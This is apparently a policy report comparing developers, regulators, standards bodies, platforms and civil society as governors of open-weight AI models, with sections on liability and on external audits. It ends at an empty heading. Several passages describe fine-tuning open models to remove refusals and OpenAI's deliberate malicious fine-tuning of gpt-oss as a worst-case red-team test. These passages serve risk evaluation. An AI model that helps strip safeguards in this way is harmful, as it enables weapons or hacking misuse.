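# Who should lead on governing open foundation models: developers, regulators, standards bodies and civil society

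## Open models, the work of governing them and who could do it

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that other people can adapt to many uses, from chatbots to factory inspection. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the model itself, so that anyone with enough hardware can run it, change it and pass it on. Once a model is published, no single party controls it. It isn't obvious who should do the work that still has to be done, which includes checking the model, explaining what it is, writing rules for it and enforcing them.

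### What counts as open

The developer of an open model mainly publishes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that turn an input into an answer. Kimi K3, which the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Anyone who has the weights can run the model without asking the developer. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples, for example to teach it a new language or to stop it from refusing dangerous requests.

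The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) sorts the ways of sharing a model into seven levels. At the first, nobody outside the company can use the model. The second gives access through an app, the third through a programming interface (an API, which lets other software send requests), and the fourth through an API that lets customers fine-tune the model on the company's terms. At these four levels the weights stay with the developer or its partners, and the model is closed. At the fifth, anyone can download the weights. The top two levels add the training data and code, with or without restrictions on use.

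An open-weight model is one that has reached the fifth level, whatever else comes with it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) uses the same threshold. It counts a model as open even if the developer keeps the data and code private, sets a minimum age for users or forbids certain uses. "Open model" has that meaning from here on.

An open-source model must offer more than open weights. It must come with enough weights, code and information about its data, under free enough terms, to meet a stated definition of open source, and there is more than one such definition. Few well-known models do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, asks for in its definition. Meeting a definition is possible, though, and Mozilla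 also describes a Swiss public consortium that published the weights, data and training code of a national model. Everyday usage mostly ignores the distinction between open source and open weights. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro open-source and then explains that, for AI, the term mainly refers to open weights. This loose usage matters for governance because outsiders can use the weights to test what a model does, but not to see what went into it.

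### What a developer gives up on release

On 23 October 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own API only and promised to publish the weights by 4 November (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It published them on 4 November (Raschka 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). During the twelve days the model was closed, Moonshot could have withdrawn it, repaired it for every customer at once or cut off an abusive account. Moonshot can still do these things on its own service, but it has no such control over the copies that other people hold.

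A developer can open a closed model at any time but can't close an open one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the problem. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open models, so it partly reflects a developer's view. Limiting who may download the weights doesn't help much. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's LLaMA 1 in March 2023 as proof of how hard such limits are to enforce, and note that users can share weights over peer-to-peer networks whatever the developer wants.

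Removing an open model from the big download sites is still a real barrier for casual wrongdoers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though a determined one will find a copy that somebody stored or re-uploaded. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* adds that stopping downloads slows a model's spread, and that a developer can make the old version obsolete sooner by offering a safer one. But users have to choose to install the replacement, whereas the developer of a closed model can push a fix to everyone.

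Developers who release open models also lose the ability, by default, to see how those models are used. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish three places where an open model can run: on the user's own machines, on rented general-purpose cloud servers, or on a service that specialises in running models for others. The specialised services at least know which models they are running, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them, but there is no provider to arrange it with when users run a model on their own machines.

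Even the number of people who use open models is a guess. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the largest download site, and explains why download counts can understate or overstate use. A company that downloads a model once and then serves it to many customers from its own servers counts as one download, while automated software tests download the same small model again and again.

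Developers can almost never take back an open model once they have released it. They also lose some of their ability to see how it is used, though others in the supply chain can often see what they can't.

### One model's path to its users

Alibaba's Qwen is the most widely used family of open models, and one branch of it shows the usual stages an open model goes through. As the developer, Alibaba picks the training data, runs the tests, writes the licence and decides whether to release the model. Until release, it can see everything done with the model and stop any of it. Afterwards, it can publish advice and newer versions, and sue if it learns that someone has breached its licence.

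In late 2025 the AI Singapore programme released Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, a version of Alibaba's Qwen adapted for Southeast Asian languages. AI Singapore is a modifier, meaning that it changed a released model and published the result. A modifier knows what it added and how the altered model behaves. It can strengthen the original safeguards or break them, sometimes by accident, and it can decide not to publish. It doesn't know what was in the original training data unless the developer tells it. AI Singapore worked with Alibaba, so Alibaba knew about the model, but most modifiers have no reason to contact the original developer. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), counts more than 100,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face alone.

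The next actor is the hosting platform, such as Hugging Face, its Chinese counterpart ModelScope, or Civitai. A platform can see a model's files, the account that uploaded them, the accompanying documents and the number of downloads. It can refuse a model, delist it or restrict who may download it. It can't see how a model is used after download, but if it also runs models for its visitors, it can monitor that use much as an app maker can. A developer's restrictions on use can also get lost at this stage. Tse and colleagues report that they don't reliably carry over when somebody uploads a modified copy.

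A deployer puts the model inside a product. Suppose a bank builds a customer-service assistant on the Singapore model. The bank can see the assistant's questions and answers, filter them, suspend a customer or switch the model off, but it can't see any other deployment. Some companies both adapt and deploy models. BOE, a Chinese maker of display panels, adapted domestic open models with its own production data and runs them in its factories.

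End users see answers, often without knowing which model produced them, and can complain or leave. But a user who downloads the weights and runs them at home is also the deployer and perhaps the modifier, and nobody else is there to see or stop what they do.

*Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) sets out a longer version of this chain, based on a workshop that the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, held with GitHub. Its example is sexual images of real people made without their consent. Developers can screen such material out of the training data, developers and modifiers can both build in filters, hosts can remove models tailored to making it, and app makers can add detection and a way to report it. Social networks can limit the spread of whatever gets through. Each step only partly solves the problem, and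 the steps needn't happen in that order. Srikumar and colleagues warn that with so many parties involved, responsibility can end up "falling through the cracks". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists as unclear who should be held responsible for an open model that someone else has altered to do harm.

### Four tasks

Auditing is the assessment of a model, or of its developer's practices, by someone other than the developer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on hacking tasks and simulated networks, as reported in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Once the weights are public, an auditor needs nobody's permission, but the result can no longer affect the decision to release. In 2026, by its own account, Z.AI instead had vetted security partners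 evaluate GLM-5.3 first, then widened access in stages and released the weights once the safety tests were complete. The UK AI Security Institute considers access to the weights important for a serious audit, because questioning a model can't show how it would behave after someone retrained it.

Disclosure means telling outsiders how a model was developed, what it can do and where it fails. Developers usually do this in a model card, a document published with the model. Longer technical reports serve the same purpose, such as the one Moonshot published with the weights of Kimi K3.

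Standard-setting means writing agreed rules, such as what a model card must contain or what an audit must test. These rules aren't binding until a law or contract adopts them. TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, has called on developers and open-source communities to draw up shared rules, tell users about the risks that come with a download, and state which uses are prohibited.

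Enforcement means making people comply with rules and imposing consequences if they don't. A hosting platform enforces its own terms when it removes a model built to undress people in photographs. States can enforce rules through law. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging Chinese scheme that would require a security review for the most capable open models and keep the most sensitive ones inside the country.

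### Who could lead, and how to compare them

Leading on one of these tasks means having primary responsibility for it, while others contribute. There are four obvious candidates. Developers are the organisations that trained the models. Regulators are public bodies with power to apply binding rules, such as the Cyberspace Administration of China or the European Union's AI Office. Standards bodies range from state committees like TC260 to industry foundations. Civil society includes academics, journalists, non-profit groups and volunteer communities, as long as they act independently of companies and governments.

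Hosting platforms also belong on the list, though they don't fit neatly into any of these descriptions. They are mostly companies, but they didn't train most of the models they distribute. They also write rules and remove models, though no legislature gave them that job. Srikumar and colleagues point out that if a platform began to review every model before upload, it might turn from a neutral host into a publisher, which would raise further concerns. Tse and colleagues go further than most and call platforms the place "where oversight actually happens".

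"Best placed" can mean several things, so the comparison needs a yardstick. The one adopted here has five parts:

- Information: whether the actor knows, or can find out, what the task requires. With an open model this knowledge is scattered along the chain.
- Competence: whether it has the people, skills and computing power to use that information. The largest open models need expensive hardware merely to run, which rules out many university groups and charities from testing them unaided.
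- Independence: whether it stands to gain or lose from the answer.
- Legal authority: whether it can compel anyone, and how far across borders. Copies of a model cross borders freely; *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks as spreading "internationally and irreversibly".
- Legitimacy: whether the people who live with the outcome have reason to accept this actor's right to decide. Kapoor and colleagues raise the point about closed developers, who settle alone what counts as acceptable behaviour for models that millions use.

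This is a choice of criteria, not a finding. Someone who gave no weight to legitimacy, for example, could reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

The criteria conflict, most clearly for the developer. In July 2026, Moonshot knew more about Kimi K3 than anyone else because it had the training data, the unfinished versions and the test results. It also badly wanted to release the weights. Three days after the launch, it had stopped taking new subscribers because it lacked computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*), and publishing the weights would let other companies run the model on their own machines. The party with the most information about whether to release the weights therefore also had the most to gain from releasing them, though this doesn't suggest that Moonshot judged the risks badly.

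### Who makes the leading open models

Most of the leading developers of open models are Chinese. On 3 December 2026 the strongest open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models by Raschka's measure. The best American open model was Amazon's Ergo, whose weights had been public for two days. Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook models from two other Chinese companies, Xiaomi and DeepSeek, when it appeared in October, according to Franzen (2026), *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*.

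Chinese open models also lead in use, as far as anyone can count it. By March 2026, Lambert and Brand had recorded 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese open language models and 723 million of American ones. In February, 70 percent of new derivatives were built on a Chinese model and 4 percent on a European one. Mozilla looked at traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. Eight of the ten busiest models there in August 2026 were open, and seven of those eight came from China.

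The Chinese government has direct authority over most of the companies that decide whether to release a leading open model and in what form. Most other governments have no such authority, and their influence begins later in the supply chain, with Hugging Face (based in New York), those who modify models within their borders, and businesses that build downloaded models into products.

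## The arguments for each possible leader

Most published proposals for dividing this work date from 2023 and 2024, when the familiar open models were Meta's Llama 2 and the image generator Stable Diffusion. Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, could still describe the companies deciding on releases as mostly Western. Their paper came out of a meeting that the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, held with experts from AI companies, universities and non-profit groups. Most leading open developers are now Chinese, so some of the advice from those years was written for companies that no longer lead. Some of the reasoning behind that advice holds up better than the rest.

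### Developers

The argument for developers is that only they can change what goes into a model before its release, and some problems can be fixed only at that stage. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler et al., 2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion. Users could easily disable the safety filter in its first version, so its developer, Stability AI, removed inappropriate content from the training data for later versions. A regulator could have ordered Stability AI to make that change but could not have made it itself.

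Seger and colleagues wanted developers to test a model more thoroughly if they planned to open it. In particular, testers should be able to fine-tune the model before release, because somebody will certainly do so afterwards. They also wanted developers to consider staged release, which means giving a few vetted parties access first and everyone else access later, if at all. Developers have since done some of this. According to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, OpenAI delayed its open model gpt-oss in July 2025 and deliberately fine-tuned it to carry out malicious tasks. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages.

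But these acts are voluntary, and one developer's caution doesn't bind the others. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models and released it. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) compares another pair of models. Anthropic, which keeps its models closed, warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people seeking chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's open R1 model, updated the same month, scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so the comparison doesn't prove that R1 was dangerous. But nobody outside the two companies could check whether they had applied the same standard.

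On the five criteria, developers do very well on information and competence and poorly on the other three. They profit from releasing models or from withholding them. Their only legal tool after release is the licence, which is weak. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese researchers adapted Meta's Llama for military use although its licence forbade this. On legitimacy, Bateman and colleagues describe release decisions as resting on a largely private weighing of commercial incentives and emerging norms.

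Bateman and colleagues credit companies for publishing risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which they promise to act. The early thresholds raised the standing of safety testing inside the companies and gave the British and South Korean governments a starting point for negotiating commitments with sixteen companies in May 2024. But the thresholds were abstract, and the companies hadn't fully specified how they would enforce them. Özcan and colleagues report that Meta later released Llama 4 without publishing an assessment against its own framework. Developers have to do the safety work before release, but there seems to be little reason to rely on their word for the results.

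### Marginal risk and where to act

A different objection to developer leadership is that the model may be the wrong place to intervene. Judging that requires an estimate of marginal risk, the risk an open release adds to what closed models and older technology already make possible. It is the risk with the release minus the risk without it. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for estimating it. One of their two worked examples is the making of sexual images of real people without their consent:

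1. Identify the threat. The culprits are typically individuals, or groups on services such as Telegram, who target public figures and people they know.
2. Establish the risk that exists without open models. People have long used Photoshop for this, and by 2020 a single Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. List the existing defences. Social networks can remove the images, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across sites.
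4. Look for evidence of added risk. Users can fine-tune an open image model on one particular person and share the result, which people with no expertise can then use. A closed developer can block such requests, while users can easily get round the safeguards of an open model.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread isn't feasible. Cracking down on versions tailored to this abuse is.
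6. State the uncertainties. Abuse may move to smaller or encrypted services, for instance.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk here. They applied the same steps to software that finds security holes and concluded that open models added little risk. Attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use the new models too, and there was no known case of a malicious user succeeding at this with an open model. That conclusion, from February 2024, assumed that better models wouldn't dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. The UK AI Security Institute now tests open models on attacks against simulated networks, so anyone relying on the old result has to redo the analysis from the fourth step. The method has held up better than that finding. Kapoor and colleagues also applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis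 incomplete in six.

Marginal risk analysis tends to favour acting on later stages of misuse, because a wrongdoer usually needs more than a model's output. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) examines each threat separately. Propaganda is harder to spread than to write, so the paper favours action on the online platforms that control its reach. A fraudulent email does its damage through the malicious software attached to it, which browsers and operating systems can catch. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon still needs a laboratory and materials, so sellers of genetic sequences can screen their customers. These measures work whichever model the wrongdoer used, if any. Licensing large training runs, by contrast, would miss the image models behind much of the documented abuse, because those cost far less to train.

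Seger and colleagues are less confident about defence. They argue that publishing ordinary software helps defenders more than attackers because many people find and fix the flaws. With highly capable models, they expect the advantage to shift towards attackers, who can remove safeguards and add dangerous abilities, while fixes take a long time to develop and may never reach the copies in use. Choke points also exist for only some threats, and there may be fewer between a model and its victim when the model itself carries out the attack over a network.

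The baseline is also a problem, because developers usually compare a new model with whatever is already available, and each release then becomes part of what is available. Suppose each of ten successive open models makes some attack 5 percent more likely to succeed than before. Every developer can truthfully say its own model adds little, yet after the tenth the attack is 63 percent more likely to succeed than at the start. Özcan and colleagues object to OpenAI's reasoning about gpt-oss on similar grounds, because it rested on "a moving target". Bateman and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the effects of AI generally, which can build up too gradually for decision-makers to notice.

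But if nine similar models are already in circulation, holding back the tenth prevents very little. Bateman and colleagues themselves expect that the added risk and benefit of each new release may shrink as open models multiply. Comparing a model with its predecessors is a sensible way to decide whether to hold it back, but it is poorly suited to measuring how much risk the whole series has added. Measuring that total requires a fixed starting point and someone to keep records across developers, which a standing public body could do better than any one company.

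### Regulators

Only a government can make an unwilling developer test a model before release, or forbid the release. Seger and colleagues consider regulation the only way to enforce compliance before release. They say a state could demand a risk assessment, a report of any dangerous capabilities, access for government auditors and perhaps a licence, and fine developers who don't comply. They expect that without such pressure some developers would pick "friendly" assessors who share their outlook or depend on their money. Governments also hold information about weapons and attacks that no company has, so national security is the most natural field for them to test.

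Bateman and colleagues, some of whom come from companies that government evaluations would affect, argue that very few governments have the capacity to do useful evaluations. Those that could build it may not keep paying for it. Security tests may have to stay secret, which makes it hard for anyone else to trust the methods. Political leaders may also distort or misunderstand the results.

Another concern is regulatory capture, in which regulated companies bend the rules to their own advantage. OpenAI and Anthropic both want more scrutiny of open models, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that closed developers stand to benefit from it. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say it could amount to capture. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, correctly points out that developers lose control of open models when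 they release them, but his company would still gain from the rules. Seger and colleagues conceded in 2023 that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain a competitive advantage, but they thought intervention was still justified because release is irreversible.

Rules can also hurt open developers unintentionally. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which called for continuing reports on who owned and possessed the weights of certain powerful models. That makes sense for a company that guards its weights, but much less for one that has published them. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of watermarks, hidden marks that identify text as machine-made. Several governments asked for them, but the methods of 2023 didn't survive fine-tuning, so open developers couldn't guarantee them.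 Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* goes further, calling policies that impede open-weight developers the greatest single potential threat to American leadership in AI.

Governments have done only part of what Seger and colleagues asked. President Trump rescinded the Biden order in January 2025. The later American safety review of new models is voluntary. According to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, it apparently leaves out open models, in part because Nvidia and a new start-up lobby campaigned for open AI. In Europe, a voluntary code published in July 2025 helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. The code covers both open and closed models, but it concentrates on documentation and on safeguards before release, because open models are so difficult to monitor afterwards.

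Regulators have the best claim to authority, but those outside China have no power over most of the companies that decide on the leading releases. People outside China have no say in how Beijing uses its power over those companies, just as most of the world had no say in the United States' decision to leave open models out of its review.

### Standards bodies

Seger and colleagues wanted standards bodies or industry groups to agree standards on which parts of a model to release and when, as an option between developers' own judgement and law. These groups would work out which combinations of weights, code and training data let people use, reproduce or modify a model, and base their release guidance on that. Open-source communities would be centrally involved, so that the rules didn't restrict more than necessary. The standards would make industry practice more consistent and could be a step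 towards regulation, since a legislature could adopt a text that experts had already agreed. Companies in different countries can also follow the same standard without waiting for a treaty.

The obvious weakness of standards bodies is their speed. Özcan and colleagues would prefer formal global standards from a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), but consider the process too slow for models that change every few months. Another weakness is representation. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* criticizes existing norms for coming mainly from the practice of closed developers. Seger and colleagues noticed this problem early. One candidate they named for writing the standards was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members had mostly not opened their most advanced models.

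As a stopgap, Özcan and colleagues want AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that study advanced models, to lead on risk thresholds and test methods. One of them, the UK AI Security Institute, has promoted the safety case, a structured argument that ties each claim about a system's safety to evidence. Özcan and colleagues would use the same approach to decide whether a model is safe to open. The institutes have technical staff and can work with security agencies, but they also depend on their governments' priorities, which differ. Singapore's institute seemed more interested in particular applications than in the most advanced models, and the future of the American institute was uncertain when Özcan and colleagues wrote. Their plan would therefore move the technical part of standard-setting to state bodies that mostly lack the power to compel anyone.

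Two years after Seger and colleagues made their request, Özcan and colleagues still found no commonly adopted standard for when a developer may publish an advanced model's weights. The Open Source Initiative completed its definition in 2024, but that covers when a system counts as open source, not when release is safe. The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in 2026 is a newer attempt at a release standard.

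### Civil society

Independent researchers and journalists can examine an open model without permission, and they have a record of finding what developers miss. Kapoor and colleagues point to earlier digital technologies, where scrutiny by members of marginalised groups exposed harms that the makers had overlooked. Open weights also let researchers repeat one another's work, whereas closed developers regularly retire models that studies depended on. Even a closed developer that welcomes academics decides what they may examine, which Seger and colleagues call "independence by permissions", and publishing the weights removes much of that control.

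Researchers need a model's training data to trace a bias to its origin and to check whether test questions were in the data, which could distort the model's scores. Most open developers keep this data private. Independent researchers and civil society groups also need funding. Kapoor and colleagues want public funding agencies to pay for research into risks while keeping it independent of developers. Bateman and colleagues ask for direct support to civil society groups and to researchers in poorer countries.

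Civil society also lacks a mandate. Seger and colleagues observe that open-source communities are fairly uniform in income, culture, gender and geography, though often better than technology companies at including others, so giving them power isn't the same as giving it to the public. Non-profit groups have their own causes and funders, and nobody has to obey them. Civil society has a strong claim to lead on auditing, where its independence matters most. On enforcement, it can embarrass a company or inform a regulator, but someone else decides what to do.

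### Sharing the work

Several authors would divide the duties, since each candidate lacks something. The most detailed division came from a workshop that the Partnership on AI and GitHub held in April 2024. Srikumar and colleagues list fifteen measures from it and name one or more primary actors for each. Developers have primary responsibility for twelve, alone or with others. App makers have it for six, hosting platforms for five, and those who modify models for one, which is safety measures suited to a particular use. Developers filter the data, arrange internal and outside tests, write the guidance and stage the release. Platforms moderate the models they host. Platforms and app makers punish people who break the rules, because they can suspend users' accounts.

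Srikumar and colleagues acknowledge weak points in the list. Usually only the rights holder or an agent can enforce a licence, and platforms can act far better against registered users who upload models than against people who download them. Even after assigning duties, they end by asking which actors are best suited to which measures. Their table helps a company see what it could do, but where three actors share a duty, each can assume that another has done it.

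Kapoor and colleagues tried to prevent such gaps by advising each group separately. Developers should say which safety practices they have applied and which they leave to others, and companies that build on a model should ask before they adopt it. Policymakers should fund independent research and assess how a proposed rule would affect open developers before passing it. Competition regulators should measure whether open models lower prices and widen choice, since the economic benefits were largely undocumented. Bommasani and colleagues also ask policymakers to consult open developers first. *Considerations for governing open foundation models* (2024), the version published in *Science*, repeats their warning about uneven effects. On the evidence so far, the American review has spared open developers a burden but has not produced the independent evidence that Kapoor and colleagues wanted.

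*Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* argues for sharing power on grounds of legitimacy. Because AI will affect everyone, it argues, ordinary people should have part of the decision-making authority, some control over the agenda and a continuing role rather than occasional consultation. The main precedent is Porto Alegre, a Brazilian city of 1.3 million, where more than 14,000 residents a year met to decide how to spend over a tenth of the city budget, and corruption and capture declined. The US Commerce Department took a small step in this direction when it drew on 332 public comments for its 2024 report on open models.

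Nobody can correct the release of an open model the way a city can correct a bad budget the following year. A release also affects people who live far outside the area any assembly could cover. Public deliberation therefore looks better suited to setting the general conditions for release, such as how much risk is acceptable, than to judging a particular model in the weeks before its launch. Developers, regulators, standards bodies and civil society will probably have to share the work of governing open models, but each task still needs someone who is accountable if it isn't done.

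### Who pays for harm

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, is one way to hold developers accountable. Seger and colleagues suggest holding them liable for harm that they could reasonably have foreseen or could have avoided by taking due care. American law already has doctrines that might apply: negligence, liability for defective products, and strict liability (which requires no fault) for abnormally dangerous activities. A developer who expects to pay for harm has a reason to test thoroughly, and the state doesn't have to prescribe how. But courts act only after the harm, and cause and blame are hard to establish when a criminal has misused the model. Seger and colleagues therefore see liability as a supplement to regulation, not a replacement for it.

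Bommasani and colleagues object that liability for what people do with a model would fall hardest on open developers. Suppose a fraudster takes an open voice model, strips out its safeguards and uses it to trick a pensioner out of her savings. A closed developer could have watched for such use, required a credit card and closed the account. The open developer could do none of this. If it were liable for every use of its model and all modified copies, it would carry a risk that it could neither monitor nor limit, and the sensible response would be to stop releasing models. Some closed developers already promise to cover copyright claims against their customers, which is much easier to do when they control how people use the product.

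Disclosing training data can similarly expose a developer to liability. Copyright owners sued Stability AI over its use of LAION, a public collection of images that they said included their work. A company that hides its data is harder to sue for the same conduct. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that requiring companies to disclose training data may help in some cases, since it would remove the advantage of secrecy.

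The two positions are closer than they look. Bommasani and colleagues mainly object to holding developers liable for all downstream harm, whereas a due care test would depend on what the developer did before release. A developer of open models can meet that test by screening its data, testing fine-tuned versions and documenting the risks. But what counts as due care remains unclear. AI Frontiers argues that developers of open models above legal size or cost thresholds face indeterminate liability, with no clear path to compliance.

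Several proposals would give developers a safe harbour, meaning conditional protection from liability. Public Knowledge (2024), an American advocacy group, raised the idea of a safe harbour for open models based on certification and testing, in a discussion of product liability. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wants to combine a liability shield for open-source AI with federal guidance (*R Street report calls for federal guidelines, liability shield*). If the developer is immune, a pensioner defrauded with the help of a modified model has to recover her money from the fraudster, whoever modified the model or a company that ran it. Microsoft (2026), in an industry letter that argues for open weights, grants that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". If nobody can find those responsible, she bears the loss unless insurance or a public fund covers it.

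Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from October 2026, also includes a safe harbour, but from antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade. Leading American companies want the law to let them cooperate on security, including against the copying of their models. Felstead (2025) explains that fear of antitrust action may deter even beneficial cooperation on safety, such as joint testing. Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, gives the example of companies agreeing to pause development, which would be a hard case in court.

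In exchange for this protection, the Manhattan Institute would have companies commit to releasing capable open models on a predictable schedule, once each model passed independent risk evaluations. This would give outside auditors a say before release, which hardly any other proposal does without a licensing law. The commitment would apply only to companies that wanted the antitrust protection, so it would not cover Moonshot or Alibaba. A fixed schedule could also pressure evaluators to pass a model on time.

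Protection from antitrust law does not settle who compensates the pensioner. Her claims against the developer would not change, and a company that had opened more models would face more such claims. It might well ask for a liability shield next. It would be fairer to hold developers liable for carelessness before release, and modifiers and deployers liable for what they add or fail to control. Some victims would still have nobody to sue, which is a reason to act before harm occurs.

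### Which proposal gives which task to whom

| Proposal | Auditing | Disclosure | Standard-setting | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seger and colleagues | Outside assessors, with access for government auditors before release | Developers, including reports of dangerous capabilities | Standards bodies or industry groups, with open-source communities | Governments |
| Bommasani and colleagues | Independent third parties | Developers, perhaps with compulsory disclosure of training data | No lead named | Mainly at downstream choke points |
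| Kapoor and colleagues | Independent researchers, with public funding | Developers, who say which safeguards they leave to others | No lead named | Policymakers, once evidence of added risk justifies it |
| Srikumar and colleagues | Developers arrange internal and outside tests | Developers, with usage reports from platforms and app makers | Companies, together with civil society and academics | Hosting platforms and app makers |
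| Bateman and colleagues | Left open, with doubts about government leadership | Developers, who explain their release decisions | Left open | Left open |
| Özcan and colleagues | Safety institutes, with specialists in fields such as biology | Developers, who say exactly which components they release | Safety institutes, until formal standards catch up | Governments and security agencies |

All six proposals include disclosure by developers, and none would leave auditing to developers alone. They differ most over enforcement, largely because their supporters disagree about marginal risk. Supporters who expect some future releases to be too dangerous want a government able to act before release. Others think the evidence of marginal risk is thin and would rather act where the harm occurs.

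## Tests of open models and what they show about who can audit

An outside audit of an open model requires access, skill and time. Since August 2025, OpenAI, two government institutes, several non-profit groups and a few security companies have tested open models and published their findings. Most finished testing after the weights were public.

### What a test has to cover

The developer of a closed model can test the product that its customers will use, including the filters that block dangerous answers and the monitoring that catches abusers. Anyone who downloads an open model can leave out the filters and monitoring. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes such external tools as trivial to disable. The downloaded weights retain the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can undo it.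 Thousands of text models retrained to remove these refusals are in circulation. Casper and colleagues expect that enough further training will defeat any model's safeguards, so protective techniques can only make removing them more laborious.

Testing an open model as released shows only the minimum harm it could do. According to Tse and colleagues, testers who want to get closer to the maximum have to alter the model as an attacker would, which requires access to its weights and internal workings. They distinguish four kinds of attacker, from ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. A professional team can publish a version without safeguards that anyone can then run, so an auditor has to imitate a well-equipped attacker even if hardly any real users could do the same work.

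Developers rarely publish tests that fit this description. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They looked for four evaluation practices that they consider suited to open weights. One family met all four, and most met none. (Casper co-wrote this review too, so the two papers aren't independent of each other.)

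### OpenAI's test of its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI ran an unusually thorough test of what an attacker could turn it into. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with expert staff and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then played the attacker, using OpenAI's own training system. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing dangerous requests, which worked almost completely and did little harm to its abilities. Next they trained it to be as good as possible at dangerous biology work, using a web browser and expert material, and at hacking, using 264 puzzles from security competitions.

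The altered gpt-oss was compared with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" danger level. In biology, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on the others. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In hacking, the extra training made little difference. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and no model, including o3, could get through any of five simulated networks without hints.

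Wallace and colleagues also found that on most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released. In further tests run with help from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the altered version scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1. OpenAI hadn't given the rival models the same malicious training, so the comparison probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead. But OpenAI used simple tools and a fairly small amount of training material, so a patient attacker might have got further than it did.

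OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the altered model didn't reach the High level, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The results contributed to the decision to release.

OpenAI also asked outsiders to comment on the method, including METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR (2025) reports that it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and that its recommendations had to concern catastrophic risk and be feasible within 14 working days. OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's seventeen recommendations. METR thinks OpenAI carried out five of the six most urgent ones.

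In the sixth, METR asked what results would put a model at the High level. OpenAI replied that it had registered thresholds for biology and chemistry internally in advance, but it didn't share them. METR also needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to a confidential draft, and it says its conclusions didn't change.

OpenAI had all the access an auditor could want, but it also set the pass mark, kept it private and decided that the model had passed. METR improved the test but had no say in the release, and OpenAI did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

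### Kimi K3 in July 2026

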